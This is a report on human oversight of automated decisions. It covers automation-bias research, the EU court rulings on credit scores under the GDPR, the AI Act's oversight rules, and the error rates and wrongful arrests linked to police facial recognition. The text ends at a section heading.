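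Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9% of the trials used to measure automation bias. The cadets were less prone to this bias and changed their answers about 40% less often overall. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the researchers said the AI had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public's rate was almost the same in both cases. The duty of transparency is meant to have the effect seen in the cadets. The warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no such effect, perhaps because it concerned fairness and the professionals were paid for performance.

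Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the difference, but they cannot prove it. In practice rounds with no time limit, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing between two options. People who can't identify an aircraft have good reason to take advice, so a simpler explanation may be that the cadets resisted bad advice mainly because they were better at recognising aircraft. If so, an employer would improve oversight more by choosing good recruiters than by teaching mediocre ones about automation bias. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 but the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

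### What reduces automation bias

Kahn and colleagues cite 2025 research by Romeo and Conti for the view that the most effective designs make people think about the advice and check it themselves. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

One way to make people think about advice is to have them decide before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. They also tested making people wait for the advice and making them ask for it. Taken together, the three measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which is a problem for companies that want to sell such software.

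Deciding first can also make people too stubborn. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record an answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They may have rejected more advice without getting better at spotting errors.

A second approach is to make advice easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze. When an explanation was as hard to follow as the maze, people had little reason to use it.

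This could explain why some explanations help overseers so little. If a hiring tool highlights the line in a CV that mentions a forklift licence, a recruiter can check within seconds whether the applicant has one. A plus sign beside "age 18–34" shows what influenced the model but gives the recruiter nothing to check. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had only explanations of the second type, which could help them find out that a model was discriminating, but not whether an applicant would be good at arithmetic.

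Correcting a mistake also has to be easy. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task, which involves labelling or extracting information. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for every error they flagged. Attitudes mattered even more, with people sceptical of AI catching more errors than those enthusiastic about it.

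That is a problem for employers that require recruiters to give a reason whenever they overrule a ranking, as the warehouse tool's instructions did in the earlier example. The reasons help anyone reviewing the overrides, but busy recruiters will agree with the ranking more often if only disagreeing requires an explanation. An employer could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including agreements, so that disagreeing wouldn't take extra work.

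The interviewed professionals wanted feedback more than any other remedy, but it can backfire. Kahn and colleagues cite findings by Lyell and Coiera that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A recruiter who hears every week that the tool was right may reasonably stop checking it. Feedback on planted errors would avoid this, because the recruiter would regularly learn about mistakes they had missed, and it could arrive the same day.

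The evidence for deciding first and for easier checking is good enough to justify trying both, particularly since they require few resources. But it comes mostly from short tasks, often done by people with no professional stake in the answer. These experiments did not follow overseers through months of ordinary work, long enough for boredom and deadlines to take effect.

### Loss of skill

Oversight may also get worse because overseers lose the ability to do the work themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

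The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes, such as a heavier workload or different patients, could explain some of the fall. Still, six percentage points is a large drop, and it appeared within months among doctors who had each done thousands of colonoscopies. If the cause was a loss of skill, the doctors had also become worse at noticing when the AI missed something.

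People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill themselves. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students access to a chatbot while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of whole answers largely avoided the harm. The study covered schoolwork, but a trainee recruiter who has only seen applicants already sorted by score has also had little practice in sorting them.

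The AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, but a recruiter who is competent when the employer installs a tool may not be three years later. As a precaution, the employer can have recruiters assess some applications every month without seeing the scores. This keeps them in practice, and comparing their judgements with the tool's can also reveal errors that would otherwise be missed. It takes up some of the time that the employer bought the tool to save. An employer that isn't willing to spend that time should at least repeat the planted-error test every year to find out whether its recruiters are getting worse.

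## Credit scores in European courts

The EU restricted automated decisions years before it regulated AI. Its main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018, and Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is "based solely on automated processing". This description is usually hard to apply to lending, because a credit agency often calculates a score and a bank then decides on the loan. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled in two credit score cases on who takes the decision in such an arrangement and what explanation the applicant can demand.

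### The SCHUFA ruling

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA groups people with similar characteristics and predicts that each person will behave as others in the group have. OQ asked for her data and wanted SCHUFA to delete entries that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but it refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

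OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether Article 22 covers the score itself. The Court ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, that it does if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but the Court found the term broad enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was a form of profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had described it as automated. For the last condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score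 is too low. A score with that much influence significantly affects the applicant, so producing it is already an automated decision.

The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain its score. The bank might have to explain its refusal, but it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score, so OQ could not have found out from either of them.

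The ruling treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. A credit agency whose scores count as decisions therefore needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. The only German provision that might have authorised such scoring dealt with the use of scores, and the Wiesbaden court doubted that it also covered their creation. The Court of Justice left that question to the German judges.

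SCHUFA's score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders use it, as the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The same score could therefore be a decision at a bank that follows it but only information at one that weighs it against payslips and rent records, and the agency may not know what each bank does. The Court also did not set a percentage of low-scoring applicants that a bank must refuse before it "draws strongly" on the scores. A bank that refuses 97% of them surely does, but it is hard to say whether one that refuses 60% does.

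The ruling also leaves open whether Article 22 applies when a bank calculates its own score and an employee confirms the result. The Court was worried about a gap in protection in cases with three parties, but here the bank has all the information. The answer depends mainly on whether the employee really makes the decision.

### A refusal over €10 a month

People subject to an automated decision under Article 22 can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15. An Austrian case tested what that means. A mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which ran the check, told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally.

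In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that this explanation was insufficient. The company added nothing to it, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her.

The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true. She had good reason to check, because the information she had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the actual assessment had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

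In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU gave people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let them contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the result it had given CK.

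The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result, often called a counterfactual explanation. This suits complex models because a company can change one fact, run the model again and report the difference, even if nobody fully understands how the model combines its inputs.

### An explanation that fails and one that could pass

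Suppose the nurse who was refused a car loan in the earlier example applies instead to a bank in Vienna that nearly always follows a credit agency's scores. The agency starts everyone at 40 points. It adds 3 points for each full year at the current address, up to five years, and 10 for a permanent job, and subtracts 25 for each unpaid debt. The bank requires 50 points. The nurse has a permanent job and moved a year ago, and the agency's records wrongly list a debt she has paid as unpaid. Her score is 40 + 3 + 10 − 25 = 28.

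When she asks for an explanation, the agency could send her this:

> Your score is S = 40 + 3 × min(a, 5) + 10e − 25d. The bank requires S ≥ 50.

The formula is correct and complete, but she doesn't know what the letters stand for or which values the agency entered. A key would help her understand a formula this short, but not one with 300 inputs. A statement that the agency had considered her address, job and payment history would also be inadequate, because she would not learn from it that one entry had decided the result.

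A better explanation might read:

> Your score was 28, and the bank requires at least 50. We used three facts: you have lived at your address for one year, you have a permanent job, and our records show one unpaid debt of €340 from March 2024. Without the debt, you would have scored 53. Living at your address for longer would not have been enough. If you have paid the debt, please send us proof. You can also ask for a person to review your score.

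The nurse can now see from the explanation which data the agency used and how a change in that data would have affected the result, so she can tell what went wrong and what to do about it. National courts decide whether a particular explanation is sufficient.

A counterfactual explanation can still mislead, because several changes might have reversed the refusal and the company chooses which ones to mention. If the model also gave women fewer points, the agency could mention the nurse's debt and leave out her sex. This would be illegal, since she is entitled to know which of her data it used, but she could not detect the omission. Someone with access to the model, usually a regulator or a court, has to check that the explanation is true.

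### How the Court weighs trade secrets

The agency has a legitimate interest in secrecy. A competitor could work out most of this simple scoring rule from a few such letters, and some applicants might learn which facts to lie about. But Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice of the EU found such a blanket rule incompatible with the GDPR.

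A company that wants to keep information secret from an applicant must give it to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see, though the applicant should learn something.

In the nurse's case, the authority might let the agency withhold the number of points for each factor but require it to name the debt and confirm that she would have passed without it. It should often be possible to protect both her interests and the agency's in this way, because she needs only the reason for her own refusal, not the weights applied to everyone that a competitor would want. Under this approach, the authority can also check the explanation against the real model.

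The procedure is slow, however. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the Court of Justice's ruling, which sent the case back to Vienna. Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for that long. The ruling will help applicants mainly if companies write better explanations without waiting for a complaint.

### When a person has really taken the decision

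A bank can avoid Article 22 by having an employee take the decision, which gives it an incentive to appoint someone who merely confirms the computer's recommendation. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

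The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new text, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

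The Act also removed the general prohibition, so UK companies may now automate most decisions with significant effects if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. If a human review turns out to be a formality, the decision is unlawful in the EU unless an exception applies, whereas in the UK the company usually only has to provide those safeguards to the applicant.

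In its guidance on AI, the UK Information Commissioner's Office says that reviewers must actively weigh a system's recommendation and be able to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated. The office also recommends analysing how often reviewers reject the system's output, and why. The Dutch data protection authority, which consulted on its own guidance in 2025, pays particular attention to working conditions, since time pressure or a confusing screen can make a reviewer's role merely symbolic.

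These tests are fairly easy to apply to a bank. A loan officer who handles 200 refusals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, too little to read several months of bank statements. To judge whether a score of 28 is right, the officer needs to see more than the number, such as the debt behind it and its date, which the officer can then ask the applicant about. A bank also limits the officer's authority, though less obviously, if it requires a manager's signature to overturn a refusal but not to confirm one, because confirming is then easier.

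The rate of changed decisions is harder to interpret. Suppose 2% of the tool's refusals are wrong. A perfect reviewer would then overturn only 2%, so a low rate doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is careless. A sample of 50 refusals would have a 36% chance of containing no errors, in which case even a perfect reviewer would change nothing. In a sample of 400, that chance falls to about one in 3,000, so a reviewer who changes none of them has almost certainly missed an error. But a regulator can draw that conclusion only if it knows roughly how often the tool is wrong.

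A high rate doesn't prove good judgement either, because a reviewer could reach 10% by overturning refusals at random. The regulator should look at which refusals the reviewer overturned and whether the reasons were sound. Even a reviewer with plenty of time and authority may defer to the score, as some radiologists did in the experiments described earlier. A test with planted errors would reveal this deference more reliably than the bank's records.

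### Proposals to change Article 22

The EU has not amended Article 22, but the Commission has proposed doing so in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. This part of the package is separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions.

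The member states also had doubts about the proposal to permit fully automated decisions in certain circumstances. *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, reports that a first draft from the Council, which represents their governments, deleted the proposal. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, describes a later compromise that keeps the prohibition but clarifies that, under the exception for contracts, an automated decision could be "necessary" even if a person could have made it.

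That clarification could matter a great deal to lenders. A strict court might find that automation is never necessary for a loan, because people assessed applications for centuries without computers. Under the compromise, that argument would no longer be enough to rule out the exception. Lenders would still have to let applicants state their case, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

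The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once it has agreed its own position. The original Article 22, as interpreted in the SCHUFA ruling, therefore remains law for now.

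### How the GDPR and the AI Act overlap

The AI Act also covers credit scoring, which it classes as high-risk. According to the text published by Osborne Clarke, the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from some special rules on using data. A bank may therefore have duties under both laws.

| | GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act Article 14 | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | High-risk systems, whether or not a person takes the final decision | Significant decisions based on the output of most systems in Annex III, if the person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
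| Who has the duty | Whoever takes the decision, which can include the credit agency | The provider, who must make oversight possible | The deployer |
| What the applicant gets | An explanation and usually human intervention and a chance to contest | No individual right | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| How the applicant can enforce it | Complaint to the data protection authority, or court action, including for compensation | Complaint to the market surveillance authority | Complaint to the market surveillance authority |

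Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right, so it will matter most when a person makes the decision with help from an AI system. If the nurse's bank nearly always follows the agency's score, she can demand an explanation from the agency under the GDPR. If a loan officer weighs the score against her payslips and refuses the loan, the GDPR right may not apply, but Article 86 entitles her to an explanation from the bank.

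This could bring back part of the problem that the Court solved in the SCHUFA case. The bank can tell the nurse that her score counted heavily against her, but it may not know that an old debt had lowered the score. Its explanation depends on the information that the provider gives deployers. Before buying a scoring service, a bank should therefore insist on receiving the main reasons for each score along with the number.

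The GDPR is broader than the AI Act in one respect, because it covers automated processing of any kind. The simple points system in the example might not count as AI if people wrote its rules by hand, but Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to it.

### Supervision or approval

Baum and Laux prefer a well-prepared supervisor to a person who approves everything without thinking, and they conclude that Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR. As worded, Article 22 depends only on whether a person took part in the decision, so unthinking approval might satisfy it, whereas Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively.

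Regulators have rejected token human involvement for years, so the comparison is a little unfair to Article 22 as they apply it. But the argument also has a practical side. Suppose a bank's tool refuses 1,000 applicants a month, 50 of them wrongly, and a loan officer has 1,000 minutes to review the refusals. If the officer must approve every refusal, each refusal gets one minute, and the officer might notice 5 of the 50 mistakes. The bank could instead send refusals out automatically after two days and have the officer spend ten minutes on each of the 100 most doubtful ones. If those contain 25 of the mistakes and the officer spots 20, supervising the tool this way corrects four times as many mistakes as approving every refusal.

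This depends on whether the bank can tell which refusals are doubtful. A random sample of 100 refusals would contain only about five mistakes, and the officer would spot four of them, so supervision would do slightly worse than approval. The bank would need good warning signs, such as a debt that the agency lists as unpaid although the applicant's bank statements show a payment.

Supervision also offers less to an applicant whose case the officer never opens. If the nurse is one of the 900, the bank's correction of 20 other refusals does not help her. Article 14 gives her no right to a review of her own case, and a regulator could reasonably find the bank's oversight effective despite the mistake. Under Article 22, she can demand that a person review her refusal, and she can take the bank to court if nobody does.

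A loan applicant need not lose the right to human review when a bank's staff stop approving each decision and supervise the system instead. If nobody has looked at her application, a refusal is still based solely on automated processing, so Article 22 of the GDPR applies alongside the AI Act. She could then benefit from the supervision and still demand a review of her own refusal.

However, this arrangement exposes the bank to the prohibition in Article 22, so it needs one of the exceptions. A bank that has a hurried officer approve every refusal can hope to stay outside Article 22, even though it catches fewer mistakes. The Council's clarification of the contract exception would weaken the incentive to do this by making it easier for banks to admit that their decisions are automated. This could protect applicants better, as long as the final law keeps their rights to human intervention and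 to contest the result.

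## Facial recognition and checks by two people

Article 14 of the AI Act lets providers decide most of the details of human oversight, but paragraph 5 sets a specific rule for remote biometric identification. These systems identify people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

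An authority can check part of this requirement by counting the reviewers, which is easier than judging whether people oversee a system "effectively". But a second reviewer helps much less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

### The exemption for police and borders

The two-person rule takes effect in December 2027, along with the other requirements for systems listed in Annex III. Under the text published by Osborne Clarke, it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A national parliament can therefore exempt its police, who can't exempt themselves. Police and border guards are the most obvious users of this technology, so the rule could end up applying mainly to other organisations, such as stadiums that search crowds for banned fans.

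The best argument for the exemption is speed, since a wanted person who walks past a camera may be gone within a minute. It doesn't apply to a search of stored photos days after a burglary, when there is time for a second officer to spend ten minutes checking the match.

The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnap victim. When police search recorded images, Article 26(10) forbids them from making any decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. They must also request authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority within 48 hours to search for a particular suspect or convicted person. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offence, so a detective trying to identify a burglar on CCTV could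 often search without it.

Article 12(3) requires the system's logs to record at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. After a wrongful arrest, an investigator could use the logs to identify the two officers who confirmed the match. But the logs need not record what each officer decided, how long they took, or whether the second already knew the first one's answer. Without those details, an investigator cannot tell from the logs whether the two checks were separate, so a provider that wants to prove they were should record those details too.

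### How many alerts are wrong

Suppose a street camera scans the faces of 100,000 people, five of whom are on a watchlist. The system has a sensitivity of 90%, so on average it flags 4.5 of the five. Its false-alert rate is 0.01%, so it also flags about 10 of the 99,995 people who are not on the list.

Only 31% of the alerts are correct, although the system is wrong about very few passers-by. The same effect appeared in the hiring example, where positive predictive value fell as suitable applicants became rarer. Officers who stopped everyone the system flagged would stop about two people by mistake for every wanted person they stopped.

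Now suppose reviewers compare the camera image with the watchlist photo before anybody acts. Each reviewer correctly confirms 95% of true matches but also wrongly confirms 20% of false ones. If p is the chance that one reviewer wrongly confirms a false match, and r is the correlation between the two reviewers' errors, then

chance that both wrongly confirm it = p² + r × p × (1 − p).

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the chance is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If r is 0.5, the chance is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The table applies the same formula to true matches.

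| | False alerts confirmed | Wanted people confirmed | Share of confirmed alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 10 | 4.5 | 31% |
| One reviewer | 2 | 4.3 | 68% |
| Two reviewers, independent errors | 0.4 | 4.1 | 91% |
| Two reviewers, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 78% |

The second reviewer prevents 1.6 mistaken stops per 100,000 faces if the errors are independent, but only half as many if they are correlated at 0.5. In both cases the police lose very few wanted people. The extra staff time is also negligible. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) estimates that 35,000 people passed the cameras during an eight-hour police operation on London's Oxford Street. At the rates in this example, that crowd would produce three or four false alerts. A country that wants to call two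 checks disproportionate would therefore have to base its argument on the seconds lost, not on staff time.

### Why reviewers make the same mistakes

One cause of correlated errors is that a reviewer may look less carefully after learning that a colleague has already confirmed a match or that the software gave it a high similarity score. The draft European standard on human oversight has a clause on this, 5.8.3, called "Manual reviewer independence mechanisms". According to the table of contents from DIN, the rest of clause 5.8 covers technical ways to prevent unreviewed identifications from being released, the review process and its interface, documentation, and reviewer competence.

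A provider could make the reviewers more independent by hiding the first reviewer's answer and the similarity score from the second. The software could also hold back the person's name until both had answered, and mix in pairs of photos known not to match, so that reviewers wouldn't expect a match.

None of this would remove the other cause, which is that some faces look alike. Suppose a third of false matches are such close lookalikes that each reviewer wrongly confirms 60% of them, and neither reviewer confirms any of the rest. Each reviewer still has an overall error rate of 20%. Even if neither influences the other, they would both confirm the same 36% of the lookalikes, which is 12% of all false matches. A correlation of 0.5 gives the same result.

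Facial recognition software makes this problem worse because it searches a large database for the most similar faces. When the right person isn't in the database, the top match may well be somebody who looks very much like them. A third person comparing the same two photos would add little. To catch these errors, an officer needs another kind of evidence, such as where the matched person was at the time of the crime.

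### Arrests after people confirmed a false match

ZME Science's *NYC man was jailed for days because of a blurry CCTV image* reports that an examiner in New York received six possible matches for the image, all Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair. The examiner chose Trevis Williams, and the report included a warning that this was not probable cause for an arrest. Detectives then put his photo in a line-up, the victim picked him, and police arrested him. The examiner's comparison failed first, but the line-up was the more serious failure because it looked like separate confirmation. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the image, so a victim who remembered that man was likely to choose him too.

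When facial recognition software suggested a Tennessee woman as the suspect in a bank fraud case, detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, compared the photos themselves. eSecurity Planet's *AI Facial Recognition Error Jails Tennessee Grandmother for Months* reports that they judged her facial features, body type and hairstyle to be similar to the suspect's, and obtained a warrant although she had no ties to North Dakota. The check failed because it used the same evidence as the software. Asking where she was on the days of the withdrawals would have been a better test.

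In Maryland, the failure extended to the warrant application. A bank investigator told a Montgomery County detective that facial recognition had identified Kimberlee Williams as a suspect. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Maryland, the detective told the court that he had confirmed her identity by comparing photos, but not that the lead came from an unknown facial recognition search. The judge therefore had no reason to question the lead. In Florida, Robert Dillon makes a similar accusation in a lawsuit, alleging that police concealed evidence showing he could not have committed the crime, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

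In a Missouri case listed in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, Christopher Gatlin reportedly spent over 16 months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. There are more than a dozen known cases in the United States, according to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. Nobody knows the true number, partly because police do not always tell defendants that they used facial recognition.

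Detroit adopted the clearest rules after a case of this kind. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* recounts that Detroit police handcuffed Robert Williams in front of his family in 2020 after a false match. He sued the following year. Under a settlement reached in June 2024, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. They need independent and reliable evidence linking a person to the crime before putting that person in a line-up. The city also agreed to audit the cases since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

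Detroit's rule deals with lookalikes better than Article 14(5) does. Two reviewers could have satisfied the European rule by separately confirming Trevis Williams's photo, whereas Detroit's rule would have required detectives to find other evidence against him before they showed his photo to the victim. The two rules would work well together, with reviewers removing obvious errors and detectives checking the remaining matches.

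### Live cameras in British tests

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, has published tests of several police systems. Its 2026 test covered live facial recognition software made by Corsight. The test used recordings from 2022, when 401 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, most of them about ten times. The laboratory ran the software on the recordings with a watchlist of about 180,000 police photos, then estimated the results for smaller lists.

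The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold. These are the estimates for a watchlist of 18,000:

| Threshold | Wanted people recognised | False alerts per 100,000 people | Per 100,000 Black women | Per 100,000 white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 120 | 502 | 12 |
| 50 | 92% | 52 | 267 | 0 |
| 55 | 89% | 17 | 83 | 0 |
| 60 | 87% | 5 | 33 | 0 |
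| 63 | 83% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Police have used a threshold of 55 in some operations. The National Physical Laboratory considered the software equitable at that setting because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because only three volunteers, one of them a Black woman, caused false alerts at 55, too few for the test to have had much chance of finding a significant difference. At 50, ten volunteers caused false alerts and the difference was significant. The estimated false alert rate for Black women at that setting is about one in 375, well above the limit of one in 1,000 that national police guidance suggests for most operations.

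The size of the watchlist matters as much as the threshold. Cutting the watchlist from 18,000 photos to 1,800 lowers the expected number of false alerts at a threshold of 55 from 17 to fewer than two. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), which has used other software, regularly searches for 16,000 to 17,000 faces, according to Computer Weekly's *Metropolitan Police needs effective constraints on live facial recognition use, court hears*. A force could reduce mistaken stops by leaving out people it has no reason to expect in the area.

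### Searches of the Police National Database

British police also run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photos. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software used for these searches on a database of 180,000 photos. The table shows how often a search for someone not in that test database still returned at least one candidate.

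| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0% | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| Black women | 0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0% | 0% | 8.4% |

When the right person was in the database, the software found them in 91.9% of searches at a threshold of 0.9, 99.0% at 0.8 and 99.8% at 0.7. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports a rate of over 99% at the setting police use, which suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. Raising it to 0.9 would remove the false matches in the test, and with them the inequality in who is falsely suspected. But the software would then miss suspects unequally, failing to find 13% of Black people and 2% of Asian people.

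The people at risk from a false match are those whose photos police already hold, usually people from the same group as the person police are looking for. The laboratory calculated that if searches reflected the mix of people police arrest, Black women would make up 9% of the wrong top matches at a threshold of 0.7, although they make up about 1% of arrests.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the biased one. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had not known about the bias. Its deputy commissioner said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier,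 despite its regular contact with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and the police.

The Home Office has bought replacement software from Idemia, which police forces can start using in 2027. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the software made no mistakes for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 (Cognitec's software uses a different scale). Outside that range, accuracy again differed between groups. At a much stricter setting, for example, it found 90% of Black women and 95% of Black men. The volunteers' photos were mostly sharp and well posed, and the laboratory warns that police may need a different threshold for images of different quality. The software may therefore still make mistakes on a grainy still from a shop camera, even at thresholds where it made none in the test.

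### Two checks in a row

The government's main defence of the old software is that people check its results. According to the *Summary*, a trained operator compares the photos first and passes any confirmed match to an investigating officer, who reviews it and considers the other evidence. Police must also look for corroboration before they act.

The operator and the investigating officer both check the match, but their checks don't seem separate in the sense of Article 14(5), which doesn't apply in Britain. The officer receives only matches that the operator has confirmed, and so knows the operator's conclusion before checking. The officer also has other evidence, which is the right remedy for lookalikes if the officer uses it.

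Alvi Choudhury's case suggests that this doesn't always happen. In January 2026, police arrested the software engineer at his home in Southampton for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he says he has never visited. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that they held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police, which had run the search, said its officers had made their own visual assessment, but acknowledged that the arrest may have resulted from bias in the technology. The visual check evidently failed, and if officers looked for corroboration, it did not prevent the arrest.

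The laboratory left human checks out of all three tests, so its detailed figures on the software do not show how often operators and officers catch the software's mistakes. British police forces could measure this by planting false matches among their searches, as an employer could do with its recruiters. Instead, after the laboratory's findings, they reissued their existing training and guidance, and the government asked the police inspectorate to examine how the searches work.

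### The law in Britain

Parliament has not passed a specific law on police facial recognition. Forces rely on their general powers, their own policies, and human rights, equality and data protection law. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, partly because the force had not done enough to guard against racial or gender bias (Ball, 2026, *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*). The court accepted that police policies could in principle provide a sufficient legal basis.

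Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner, tested that principle in court after the Met's facial recognition system misidentified him as his brother in February 2024. Officers stopped him for about 30 minutes and demanded his fingerprints, until photos of his passport convinced them they had the wrong man. A second reviewer might well have made the same error, since brothers are among the hardest people to tell apart. Thompson's lawyers argued that the Met's policy let it place cameras almost anywhere in London. The High Court rejected the challenge on 21 April 2026, finding that the revised policy constrained the force enough.

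The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced a specific law in November. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules, and police could use only technology that had passed independent tests for bias. Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* reports that William Webster, the commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan but asked whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise.

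### The case for the cameras and the reply

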